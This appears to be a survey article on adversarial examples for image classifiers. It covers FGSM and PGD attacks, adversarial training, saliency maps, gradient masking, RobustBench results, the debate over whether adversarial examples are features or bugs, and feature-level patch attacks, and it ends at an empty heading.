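# Adversarial examples as a way to diagnose models and to train more interpretable ones

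## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and saliency maps

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take the pixel values of a picture and return a score for each label in a fixed set. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed each pixel value in a photograph by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, gave the photograph a different label.

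Saliency maps, which come from research on explaining neural networks, are images that show how much each pixel matters to a prediction. An engineer might use one to check whether a classifier that labels a photograph "husky" responds to the dog or to the snow behind it. Saliency maps and adversarial attacks both start from the derivative of the model's output with respect to the input pixels.

### What counts as a small change

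Write an image as a list of numbers $x$ between 0 and 1, and the attacker's change to it as $\delta$. A perturbation budget, ε, caps the size of $\delta$, and there is more than one way to measure size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, while the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

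The customary ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10, a test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255, which lets each of a photograph's 3,072 values change by up to 8 of the 255 steps between dark and bright. The customary ℓ2 budget is 0.5. An attacker can use all of it on one value, but spreading it evenly over the image changes each value by only about 2.3 steps. Robust accuracy, meaning accuracy on images attacked within a stated budget, therefore means little without that budget.

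Both norms roughly approximate whether two inputs look the same to a person. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used the ℓ∞ budget and left fuller measures of perceptual similarity to later research.

### Two attacks that follow the gradient

Training a classifier means lowering its loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which is large when the model with weights $\theta$ gives little probability to the correct label $y$ for an image $x$. Training normally uses backpropagation, the standard way to compute derivatives in a neural network, to find the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the derivative with respect to the pixels, $\nabla_x L$. This gradient has one entry for each pixel value, which is positive if brightening the pixel raises the loss and negative if darkening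 it does.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, keeps only the signs and moves every value by the full allowance:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The attack uses the sign of the gradient because the ℓ∞ norm limits the change to each input value separately. If the loss is roughly linear near $x$, the attacker raises it most by changing every value by the full amount allowed, in the direction that increases the loss. Under an ℓ2 limit, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) presents this variant alongside the original.

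Such tiny changes can matter because their effects add up across inputs. A linear model multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size $m$, the FGSM change shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$. No single input changes by more than $\varepsilon$, but the shift grows with the number of inputs, and images have thousands. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are linear enough to have the same weakness. When they attacked images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, a network misclassified 89.4% of them, and its average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6%.

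FGSM has held up better than the linear explanation for why it works. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this explanation and found that networks are markedly less linear in the FGSM direction than in random directions. FGSM can still succeed because it only needs a direction that increases the loss. But when the loss is curved, several short steps should increase it more than one long step.

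Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes the short steps. Despite the name, the attacker climbs the loss:

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, or outside the range of valid pixels.
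5. Repeat from step 2, typically between 7 and 100 times.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the pull back into the budget,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The loss has many peaks within the perturbation budget, so PGD could stop on a low one. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several images and found that the peaks were far apart but nearly the same height. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone would do much better than PGD.

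### Training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the worst version of each image that the budget permits:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximization is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the perturbed images. In practice, training alternates between the two. For each batch of images, it runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed batch. With seven PGD steps, each weight update requires seven extra gradient computations.

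It is not obvious that this works, because the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies it for smooth functions by showing that the gradient at the inner maximum is also the right gradient for the outer problem. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because neural networks are not smooth in the required sense and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on the experimental finding that the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

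For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, the worst perturbation can be calculated by hand. It lowers the model's margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so adversarial training penalises large weights until the model is confident enough that this reduction matters little.

Adversarial training depends heavily on the quality of its inner attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM images, and the error on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86% or more, so the improvement came from the direction of the perturbation. But the 17.9% was measured with the same one-step attack used in training. When Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM images with a large budget, the networks overfitted to that narrow set of perturbations and showed no robustness to PGD.

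"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that a PGD-trained MNIST network scored 98.8% on clean digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested, with a perturbation budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to one class.

### Saliency maps and the shared derivative

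The input gradient is the derivative of a model's score or loss with respect to each input value. The simplest saliency map, the vanilla gradient, is the input gradient of the score $f$ for the predicted class, as Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, define it:

$$\phi(x) = \nabla_x f(x)$$

A pixel is bright in a saliency map if a small change to it would change the model's score a lot. On ordinary networks, these maps tend to look like random noise, which several methods are designed to reduce by averaging.

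SmoothGrad averages the gradients computed on $n$ copies of the image, each with random noise added. According to *Interpretable Deep Learning* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2021), the gradient fluctuates sharply from point to point, and averaging over neighbouring points smooths out the fluctuations.

Integrated Gradients deals with a different defect. Once a score has levelled off, the gradient at the image can be close to zero even for pixels that the prediction depends on. The method therefore averages gradients along a straight path from a baseline $x'$, often a black image, to the actual image:

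$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + a(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,da$$

These values add up to the difference between the score at the image and the score at the baseline, a property known as completeness.

Now compare the vanilla gradient with FGSM. In a classifier with two classes, let $m$ be the score of the correct class minus that of the other, and $p$ the probability that the model gives to the correct class. For the usual cross-entropy loss,

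$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p)\,\nabla_x m$$

The right-hand side contains the saliency map of the margin $m$, multiplied by a negative scalar. FGSM keeps only the signs of this map and reverses them, while a displayed saliency map usually shows only the magnitudes. With more than two classes, the loss gradient still combines the gradients of the class scores, with weights that depend on the model's probabilities.

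Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression on handwritten 3s and 7s shows most plainly that adversarial perturbations and saliency maps both come from the input gradient. The input gradient of a linear model's score is its list of weights, which is the same for every image. Adding or subtracting the signs of those weights, scaled by 0.25, raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Viewed as an image, the same pattern of signs bore no recognisable resemblance to the difference between a 3 and a 7, so it would look like noise to someone seeking an explanation. Anything that alters the input gradient, including a different training method, must therefore alter both the attack and the explanation.

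### Gradient masking

A model can also appear robust only because its gradients are useless to an attacker, which is called gradient masking. For example, if a designer adds a step that rounds the pixel values, the derivative is zero almost everywhere, so PGD cannot use it to search for adversarial images. The measured robust accuracy goes up, but those images still exist and an attacker can find them with another method. Gradient masking also spoils explanations, since a gradient of zero gives a blank saliency map.

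*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. To try to exclude gradient masking, it accepts only models that have generally non-zero gradients, involve no randomness, and don't run an optimisation loop while classifying. It then tests each admitted model with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, some of which use gradients and others only the model's outputs.

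A defence can still do well on a fixed test because it happens to block exactly the attacks in it, so RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which people design against one particular defence after studying how it works. These attacks typically replace a troublesome component with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, or create adversarial examples on a similar model and use them against the defended one.

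The RobustBench results for CIFAR-10 show why this is necessary. The robust accuracy of a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. Another defence added a component based on differential equations to an existing robust model and scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but adversarial examples transferred from the original model reduced this to 64.20%, below the original model's own 66.56%. MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a network's activations, seemed to raise the strongest model on the list from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an adaptive attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

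Adversarial training has done much better in such tests. On RobustBench, a CIFAR-10 model trained by Mądry and colleagues' method has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, less than two points below the figure they reported in 2017. Such figures are upper bounds, since a failed attack does not prove that no attack exists. Robustness can be proved, but with a loss of accuracy. One model on the list has a guaranteed robust accuracy of 32.24% and classifies fewer than half of the clean images correctly.

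### How robust classifiers are now, and what it costs

Progress on the standard tests has been slower than in the rest of machine learning. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared standard models with all 186 adversarially trained models on four RobustBench leaderboards, and noted that the newest entry dated from 2024. AutoAttack is still the usual measure of robustness, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable one.

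| Test set and budget | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that model | Average clean accuracy lost, same architecture | Source of the best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 7.9 points | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 4.0 points | Bunzel |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | 14.0 points | RobustBench |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 8.5 points | Bunzel |

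The averages for lost accuracy come from Bunzel and cover only models for which a standard accuracy exists for exactly the same architecture. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, while ImageNet has 1,000 and much larger photographs. Robust accuracy can be measured on far fewer images than clean accuracy. In the ImageNet results of *EasyRobust* (2025), a toolkit for training robust classifiers, clean accuracy was measured on 50,000 images and robust accuracy on 5,000. The ImageNet and ℓ2 results deserve some suspicion. Both come from MeanSparse models tested only with AutoAttack, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, adaptive attacks eliminated MeanSparse's entire apparent gain in robustness.

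A standard model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard scores 94.78% on clean images and 0.0% under attack. The most robust model is almost as accurate on clean images, but it is a far larger network trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. The best standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 99.5%, so the most robust model makes about thirteen times as many mistakes on clean images as the best standard model. Bunzel took the standard accuracies from published work and did not retrain the models, so the gaps are approximate. There is little doubt that robust models are generally less accurate on clean images, since only two beat the standard accuracy of their own or a closely related architecture, each by less than half a percentage point.

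Bhusal and colleagues held the architecture and training settings fixed and changed only the training method. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 90.9% to 80.5% while robust accuracy rose from 4.8% to 54.3%. The tradeoff was much worse on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where clean accuracy fell from 96.3% to 70.8% and robust accuracy reached only 12.2%.

Robustness within a budget also does not carry over to every other disturbance. In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues on CIFAR-10 photographs with heavy artificial fog, a standard model scored 74.4%, while three robust models scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. However, adversarial training does help on average across many types of corruption.

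### Three claims about attack and explanation

Besides studying accuracy, many researchers use adversarial examples to diagnose models. Because an attack searches for the change to which a model is most sensitive, they claim that the resulting example shows where and why the model misbehaves. The cause may be an object that anyone can see, or a pattern that predicts the label well but means nothing to a person.

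Researchers have also claimed that adversarial training makes models easier to interpret. Goodfellow and colleagues mentioned in passing that it made their network's weights "significantly more localized and interpretable", and later researchers said it also made saliency maps and a network's internal features more interpretable.

The idea that robust models have clearer gradients has led to the converse claim that interpretable models are harder to attack. This claim covers both models trained to have clear gradients and models built so that a person can follow their reasoning.

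## What a small perturbation reveals about a model

Suppose an engineer uses PGD to perturb a photograph of a dog, and the classifier labels the result "plane". A person still sees a dog, so the engineer has proved that the classifier makes at least one mistake within the perturbation budget. The proof requires no theory of how the network works, but it covers only one image and one network.

One altered photograph isn't enough to diagnose a network. The engineer has to test other photographs to find out whether they share the failure. The altered pixels show where the attack changed the image, which may not be what the network responds to. To establish a cause, the engineer needs an experiment, such as removing a suspected pattern and checking whether the label "dog" comes back. To test a repair, the engineer needs to attack the network again and check that it still works on ordinary photographs.

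Nakkiran (2019) suggested in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that the attack may cause this mistake by tinting the dog slightly blue, since planes usually appear against a blue background. In that case the attack exploits something true that the classifier has learned about planes. Or the perturbation might have nothing to do with planes and merely push the image to a point where this one network behaves erratically. Researchers call a real pattern like the blue background a "feature" and an erratic point a "bug". They have argued since 2019 about whether adversarial examples come from features or bugs, and the answer determines what an engineer can learn from them.

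### Many weak clues

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, devised an artificial task in which an accurate classifier has to be fragile. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, $x_1$, usually equals the label (95% of the time, in their example), while $d$ weak features are almost pure noise:

$$x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

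With 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.02$, each feature has a mean of 0.02 times the label and a variance of 1, so its sign matches the label only 50.8% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean, but its standard deviation is only $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. The mean therefore lies two standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and a classifier that predicts the label from the sign of the average is right 97.7% of the time, which is more often than the strong feature.

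If an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.04 against the label, the mean of the average moves from $0.02y$ to $-0.02y$, two standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and accuracy drops to 2.3%. Each shift is a twenty-fifth of the feature's natural spread, so nobody could spot it from one feature. A classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its 95% accuracy, because a shift of 0.04 cannot turn +1 into −1.

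The arithmetic resembles Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that tiny changes add up across thousands of inputs, but in this task the same weights make the classifier both accurate and fragile. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier for this task has the same tradeoff. A classifier that is 99% accurate is wrong on at most 1% of examples. The strong feature is wrong on 5%, so the classifier must follow the weak features on at least four-fifths of those. An attacker who reverses the weak features can make an example with a correct strong feature look exactly like one of these cases, and the classifier will again follow the weak features. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most 19%.

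An engineer who studied the attack on the averaging classifier would find a small shift in 10,000 features and no faulty part to repair. Switching to the strong feature would make the classifier robust but lower its accuracy by 2.7 points.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. A standard linear classifier for MNIST digits gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, whereas a robust one ignored them. Standard classifiers trained only on the well-correlated pixels were robust. Adding the other pixels raised accuracy but lowered robustness.

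### Learning from wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the same effect in photographs. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation in the allowed set $\Delta$:

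$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful on natural images, but a small perturbation can reverse it. To test whether networks learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nothing else predicted the label:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Choose a target class for each training image.
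3. Perturb the image slightly, until the classifier assigns it to the target class.
4. Replace the image's true label with the target class.
5. Train a new classifier on the altered images and new labels, and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like the old one with wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues chose the target classes either at random or by a fixed rule that maps each class to one other class.

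| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, target labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. The lowest accuracies in the table are the most informative. A fixed rule might label every plane "car". A classifier that learned the visible shapes would then call real planes cars and get almost everything wrong. Guessing gives 10%, so an accuracy of 43.7% means that the classifier learned mostly from the perturbations, and that what it learned also identifies real cars.

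In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) objected that the perturbations might also contain faint traces of robust features. To measure this, he took ten features from a robust linear classifier and trained a new linear classifier only on those. With random target labels, it reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, so robust features could account for a good part of the 63.3%. (Goh compares his result with 88%, which appears to be the figure for Restricted ImageNet.) With the fixed rule, it reached only 6.81%, which is below chance. Nonlinear robust features might leak more, but they mostly point to the wrong class under the fixed rule, so Goh's objection doesn't undermine that stronger experiment.

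In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh also found a flaw in the formal definition of these features. A mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one can meet it. The fixed-rule experiment excludes this case too, because an attack would reverse only the useless part, and a classifier trained on the result would learn to associate the useful part with the wrong label.

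Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations were special. He trained a model on unaltered images with entirely wrong labels, and it still did well on the original test set. He concluded that the relabelling experiment was one case of a more general effect, in which a model learns from another model's errors. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that errors can pass on real knowledge. For example, a model that associates green backgrounds with frogs may label a horse on grass as a frog. A second model trained on that label learns the same association, and so classifies some real frogs correctly. This seems a fair answer, because a false association would not help on the test set.

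### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran showed that adversarial examples without any useful feature also exist. He trained a ResNet18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10, and then ten more from different random starting weights. His attack looked for a perturbation that made the original network $f$ choose the target class $t$ while the other ten, $f_i$, kept the correct label $y$. In place of the usual loss, it minimised

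$$L(f, x, t) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x, y)\big]$$

With a budget of 8/255, the attack succeeded 98.6% of the time. Nakkiran then tested the perturbed images on a newly trained network not used in the attack, which classified only 0.8% of them as the target class. For ordinary PGD, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%.

He then repeated the relabelling experiment, using a fixed rule to shift the labels. Networks trained on ordinary PGD examples reached 23.7% accuracy on correctly labelled test images, and those trained on his own examples reached 2.5%. The networks trained on his examples had learned to match the visible shapes to the wrong labels, as a person would expect, and their predictions agreed with the shifted labels 75.9% of the time.

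Nakkiran also built a task in which he saw no non-robust features. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the images are mislabelled. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of only 0.01 per pixel then flipped its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. The fragility was a bug caused by memorising mislabelled images.

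Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results and said they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. But they maintained that fixing the bugs will not be enough, because the useful non-robust features will still be there.

### Mostly features, at the usual budgets

If both kinds exist, an engineer needs to know which kind an attack is likely to find. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) estimated this by training four more copies of the attacked network from new random weights. For each successful attack, they measured how much the perturbation changed the copies' average output, on a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is the difference between real images of the two classes. The table counts an adversarial example as a bug if it scored below 0.10, the loosest of their three thresholds.

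| Budget (ℓ∞) | Bugs, standard model | Bugs, adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

These figures are for PGD on CIFAR-10. With a tiny budget, the attack can often reach an erratic point but cannot reverse a feature. At the usual budget of 8/255, nearly every adversarial example for a standard model exploits something the retrained copies also learned. Nakkiran had to add a second term to the loss to get bugs at that budget. These findings and the relabelling results, which Crawford and colleagues reproduced at 62.0% for random labels and 33.4% for a fixed rule, support the view that adversarial examples for standard image classifiers are mostly features.

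Transfer between networks is an imperfect test, because networks trained on the same images in the same way could also share a mistake. The relabelling experiment is better evidence, since it shows that the shared pattern helps classify real images.

However, non-robust features may not deserve to be called features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trained networks on versions of CIFAR-10 that contained only robust or only non-robust features, using one method with labels and three self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels. It scored each type of feature by the share of normal accuracy it preserved under the least favourable of the four methods. Robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. Adversarial examples also transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training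 methods, even when the architecture was the same. Non-robust features therefore seem to be shortcuts that suit networks trained with labels, and may carry little information about what is in the picture. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers a rival explanation, that attacks exploit the interference between features when a network represents more of them than it has neurons.

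### Causes that nobody can put into words

If most attacks exploit features, an engineer may correctly locate the cause of a mistake and still be unable to describe it. Goh's linear experiments suggest why. He broke CIFAR-10 images of frogs and trucks down into simple patterns and measured how useful and how robust each one was. The fine-grained patterns were less useful and less robust than the coarse ones, and no single pattern was both clearly useful and fragile, so he had to build such features by combining patterns. One way was the mixture that exposed the flaw in the definition. The other, which he thought closer to what Ilyas and colleagues meant, was to add up many fragile patterns, much as in Tsipras and colleagues' task. If the features in deep networks are sums of this kind, the engineer has no single object or texture to name.

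Ilyas and colleagues wrote that as long as models depend on non-robust features, nobody can expect explanations that are "both human-meaningful and faithful to the models themselves". A method that tidies up an explanation after training may hide the patterns that the model uses, so they argued that the training itself has to change. Other researchers have instead changed the attack, allowing it to insert only objects that a person can recognise.

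Crawford and colleagues found that a bug usually disappears when the image changes a little. After random cropping, flipping, slight rotation and colour changes, the network still gave the target label to 95.1% of ordinary PGD examples with a budget of 16/255. Of the examples made by Nakkiran's method, only 3.9% kept the target label and 85.7% went back to the correct one. If a network saw such random changes in training, an engineer could therefore use them to tell roughly which kind of failure an attack has found, without retraining anything.

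The right fix depends on the kind of failure. Crawford and colleagues tested sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. At a perturbation budget of 1/255, the share of bugs fell from 64.3% to 27.8%, and robust accuracy rose from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the perturbation needed to manipulate a feature stayed at about 0.013 per pixel value, the same as for a standard model, whereas adversarial training raised it to 0.051. An engineer who mistook features for bugs could choose sharpness-aware minimisation and see an improvement at 1/255, but at 8/255 the resulting network was right only 0.6% of the time.

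### Worst cases and ordinary failures

An attack searches for the worst input within the allowed perturbation size, and a model in use may never receive a similar input. In the task with 10,000 weak features, the attacker has to shift all of them in a coordinated direction. If each feature instead moves by 0.04 in a random direction, the shifts nearly cancel out, so the average typically moves by about 0.0004 and accuracy stays at 97.7%.

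Ordinary changes can also exceed any small limit on perturbation size. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that many natural variations cause mistakes but do not fit the mathematical definition of a small, norm-bounded perturbation. The largest comparison of the two kinds of failure, though now old, is *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), which tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Some conditions used artificial changes, including adversarial perturbations, and others used unaltered photographs from new sources. Robustness to the artificial changes often carried over little or not at all to the new photographs.

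Video was a partial exception. Neighbouring frames look almost identical to a person, but classifiers often label them differently. On the worst frame near a given one, adversarially trained models did 6.7 points better on one dataset, and 4.9 on another, than expected from their accuracy on the given frames. However, their accuracy on the given frames was lower to begin with. Among ResNet50 models, the adversarially trained ones were on average less accurate on those worst frames than the ordinary models they came from, by 8.5 points on the first dataset and 0.7 on the second.

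The type of failure can also change with the images. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tested adversarial patches, which are patterns that an attacker places in a scene, on InternVL3-2B, a model that handles both images and text. On images similar to those used to design the patches, 57.7% of attacks succeeded, and the successful attacks nearly always made the model overlook an object. On driving images from Waymo, which were not used in the design, 35.4% succeeded, but most of the failures were misplaced or mislabeled objects. A system that relies on the model cannot detect such errors, and an engineer who had studied only the original images would have prepared for overlooked objects instead.

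Some ordinary mistakes may come from the same fragile patterns that attacks exploit. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard and a robust network on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. The standard network was wrong and the robust one right on 2,140 of them, or 4.28%. When Zhang and colleagues filtered the fine detail out of these photographs, the standard network got 31.8% of them right. When they transplanted that detail into photographs that both networks had classified correctly, the standard network repeated its original mistake in only 0.17% of the new images, so whatever misled it in one photograph almost never misled it in another.

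These results are suggestive, but part of the effect may be chance. Any two networks disagree on some photographs, and Zhang and colleagues report no comparison with a second standard network. Since they selected photographs the standard network got wrong, almost any small change would correct some of its answers. Trimming 2% off the edges moved 738 of the 2,140 photographs out of the group and 873 new ones in, as one would expect if many were borderline.

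Whether the gap between worst cases and ordinary ones matters depends on the purpose. Someone defending a system against attackers has good reason to look for the worst case. But *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argued that researchers who study a type of attack for security reasons should give at least one realistic example of where the attack would matter.

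### When an attack finds nothing

A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because it covers only the perturbations the attacker tried. Tsipras and colleagues noted in 2018 that many training methods proposed as defences had already proved ineffective.

Besides the relabelled images, Ilyas and colleagues made a "robust" training set containing only the features that an adversarially trained network uses, and reported that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. Li and colleagues repeated this with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and measured a robust accuracy of 14.35% with 1,000 steps of PGD, but 12.37% with AutoAttack. The budget made a bigger difference than the choice of attack. In Crawford and colleagues' version, the network's accuracy was 42.2% at 3/255, compared with 3.7% for a standard network. At 8/255 it fell to 2.0%, while an adversarially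 trained network's accuracy was 61.6%.

Even an attack that nearly always succeeds can miss a whole class of failures. In Crawford and colleagues' PGD results at 8/255 on a standard CIFAR-10 network, bugs made up only 0.2% of the adversarial examples. Nakkiran's attack, with the same budget and a similar network, found bugs in 98.6% of its attempts. An engineer who saw only the PGD results might conclude that the network has almost no bugs.

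## Attacks built from recognisable objects

Most pixel attacks exploit patterns that nobody can name, so some researchers limit the attacker to visible features that a person can describe. The change does not have to be small. An attack succeeds if the network gives the altered image a label that a person would reject.

In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) took inspiration from the ringlet butterfly, whose wings have eye-like spots that stun predators. The spots work on different predators and against different backgrounds, and anyone can say what they look like. Casper and colleagues wanted attacks on neural networks with the same properties, since a description of one failure is of little use unless it holds for other images too.

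### Perturbing an image generator

A feature-level attack uses an image generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a realistic picture. The attacker changes the numbers in one of the generator's hidden layers, and the later layers turn them into a picture that usually contains coherent shapes and textures, whereas changing pixels directly can produce any pattern, including noise.

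In its most successful form, the attack produces a square patch:

1. Add a change $\delta$ to a hidden layer of the generator, and let the remaining layers turn the result into a patch.
2. Distort the patch at random, for example by blurring or rotating it.
3. Paste it at random places into many photographs, covering one-sixteenth of each.
4. Compute the network's loss for a chosen wrong label, the target class.
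5. Adjust $\delta$ to lower this loss, and repeat.

In symbols, the attacker solves

$$\min_\delta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[L\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\, y_{\text{target}}\big) + L_{\text{reg}}\Big]$$

where $C$ is the network under attack and $A$ pastes the patch into photograph $x$ at location $l$ after distortion $t$. Because the average covers many photographs, places and distortions, the patch cannot depend on the details of any one of them.

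The term $L_{\text{reg}}$ keeps the patch recognisable. Writing $a$ for the altered image and $p$ for the patch on its own,

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \lambda_1 TV(a) + \lambda_2 L_D(p) + \lambda_3 H\big(C'(p)\big) - \lambda_4 L\big(C'(p),\, y_{\text{target}}\big)$$

$TV$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises noise. $L_D$ is low when a discriminator, a network trained to tell generated pictures from real ones, classifies the patch as real. $H$ is low when a second classifier, $C'$, confidently assigns the patch to a single class. Because the last term has a minus sign, the total falls as $C'$ becomes less likely to choose the target class. The ideal patch therefore looks like a real object of some kind, but not like the target. Casper and colleagues used adversarially trained classifiers for $C'$ because these gave disguises that were easier to interpret.

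The patches do not fully disguise their target class. One designed to produce the label "pufferfish" clearly shows a crane, but its colours and patterns also resemble a pufferfish's, and they may stand out more once the patch is shrunk to its final size.

When Casper and colleagues pasted in real pictures of the target class, a ResNet50 gave that class an average probability of only 0.24%, so showing the network a picture of the target is not enough to fool it. They compared seven versions of the attack, and the least effective was the pixel-level one, which used neither the generator nor the disguise terms. They then printed the best 10 of 100 new patches and photographed each next to nine everyday objects, such as a banana and a toaster. The network gave the target class an average probability of 31.2%, but this varied widely between photographs.

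### The bee and the traffic light

A successful patch suggests that the network responds to the object it shows, but the patch might work through fine detail that people don't notice. Casper and colleagues therefore tested their guesses with copy/paste attacks. They pasted an ordinary picture of the suspected object into an ordinary photograph and checked whether the label changed as predicted.

In one case, Casper and colleagues wanted the network to label bees as flies. A pixel-level patch made for this purpose showed only fine texture, while the feature-level patches contained coloured circles. They guessed that the network would label a bee as a fly if colourful balls appeared with it. A traffic light also has coloured circles, so they pasted one into a photograph of a bee. The network's output changed from "bee" with 55% probability to "fly" with 97%.

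The attack had never used a picture of a traffic light, so this result is much better evidence for the guess than the patch itself. It does not show how often the trick works, because Casper and colleagues tried up to ten natural pictures for this attack and illustrated it with the six bee photographs, out of 50, in which the probability of "fly" rose most. It also does not prove that the circles matter, since a traffic light has other properties.

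The traffic light seems to matter only in combination with the bee. Casper and colleagues used feature visualisation, which searches for the image that most strongly activates a chosen neuron, to find images with a high score for "fly". These contained little that resembled a traffic light, so they did not reveal that one could change a bee's label to "fly". Similarly, attacks on photographs of Indian elephants suggested that a blue object would produce the label "African elephant", but feature visualisation showed no sign of this.

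The patches also revealed simpler associations. Patches for "barbershop" had the stripes of a barber's pole, which is reasonable. Patches for "bikini" showed a particular type of skin, which Casper and colleagues considered a socially harmful bias.

### Automating the search

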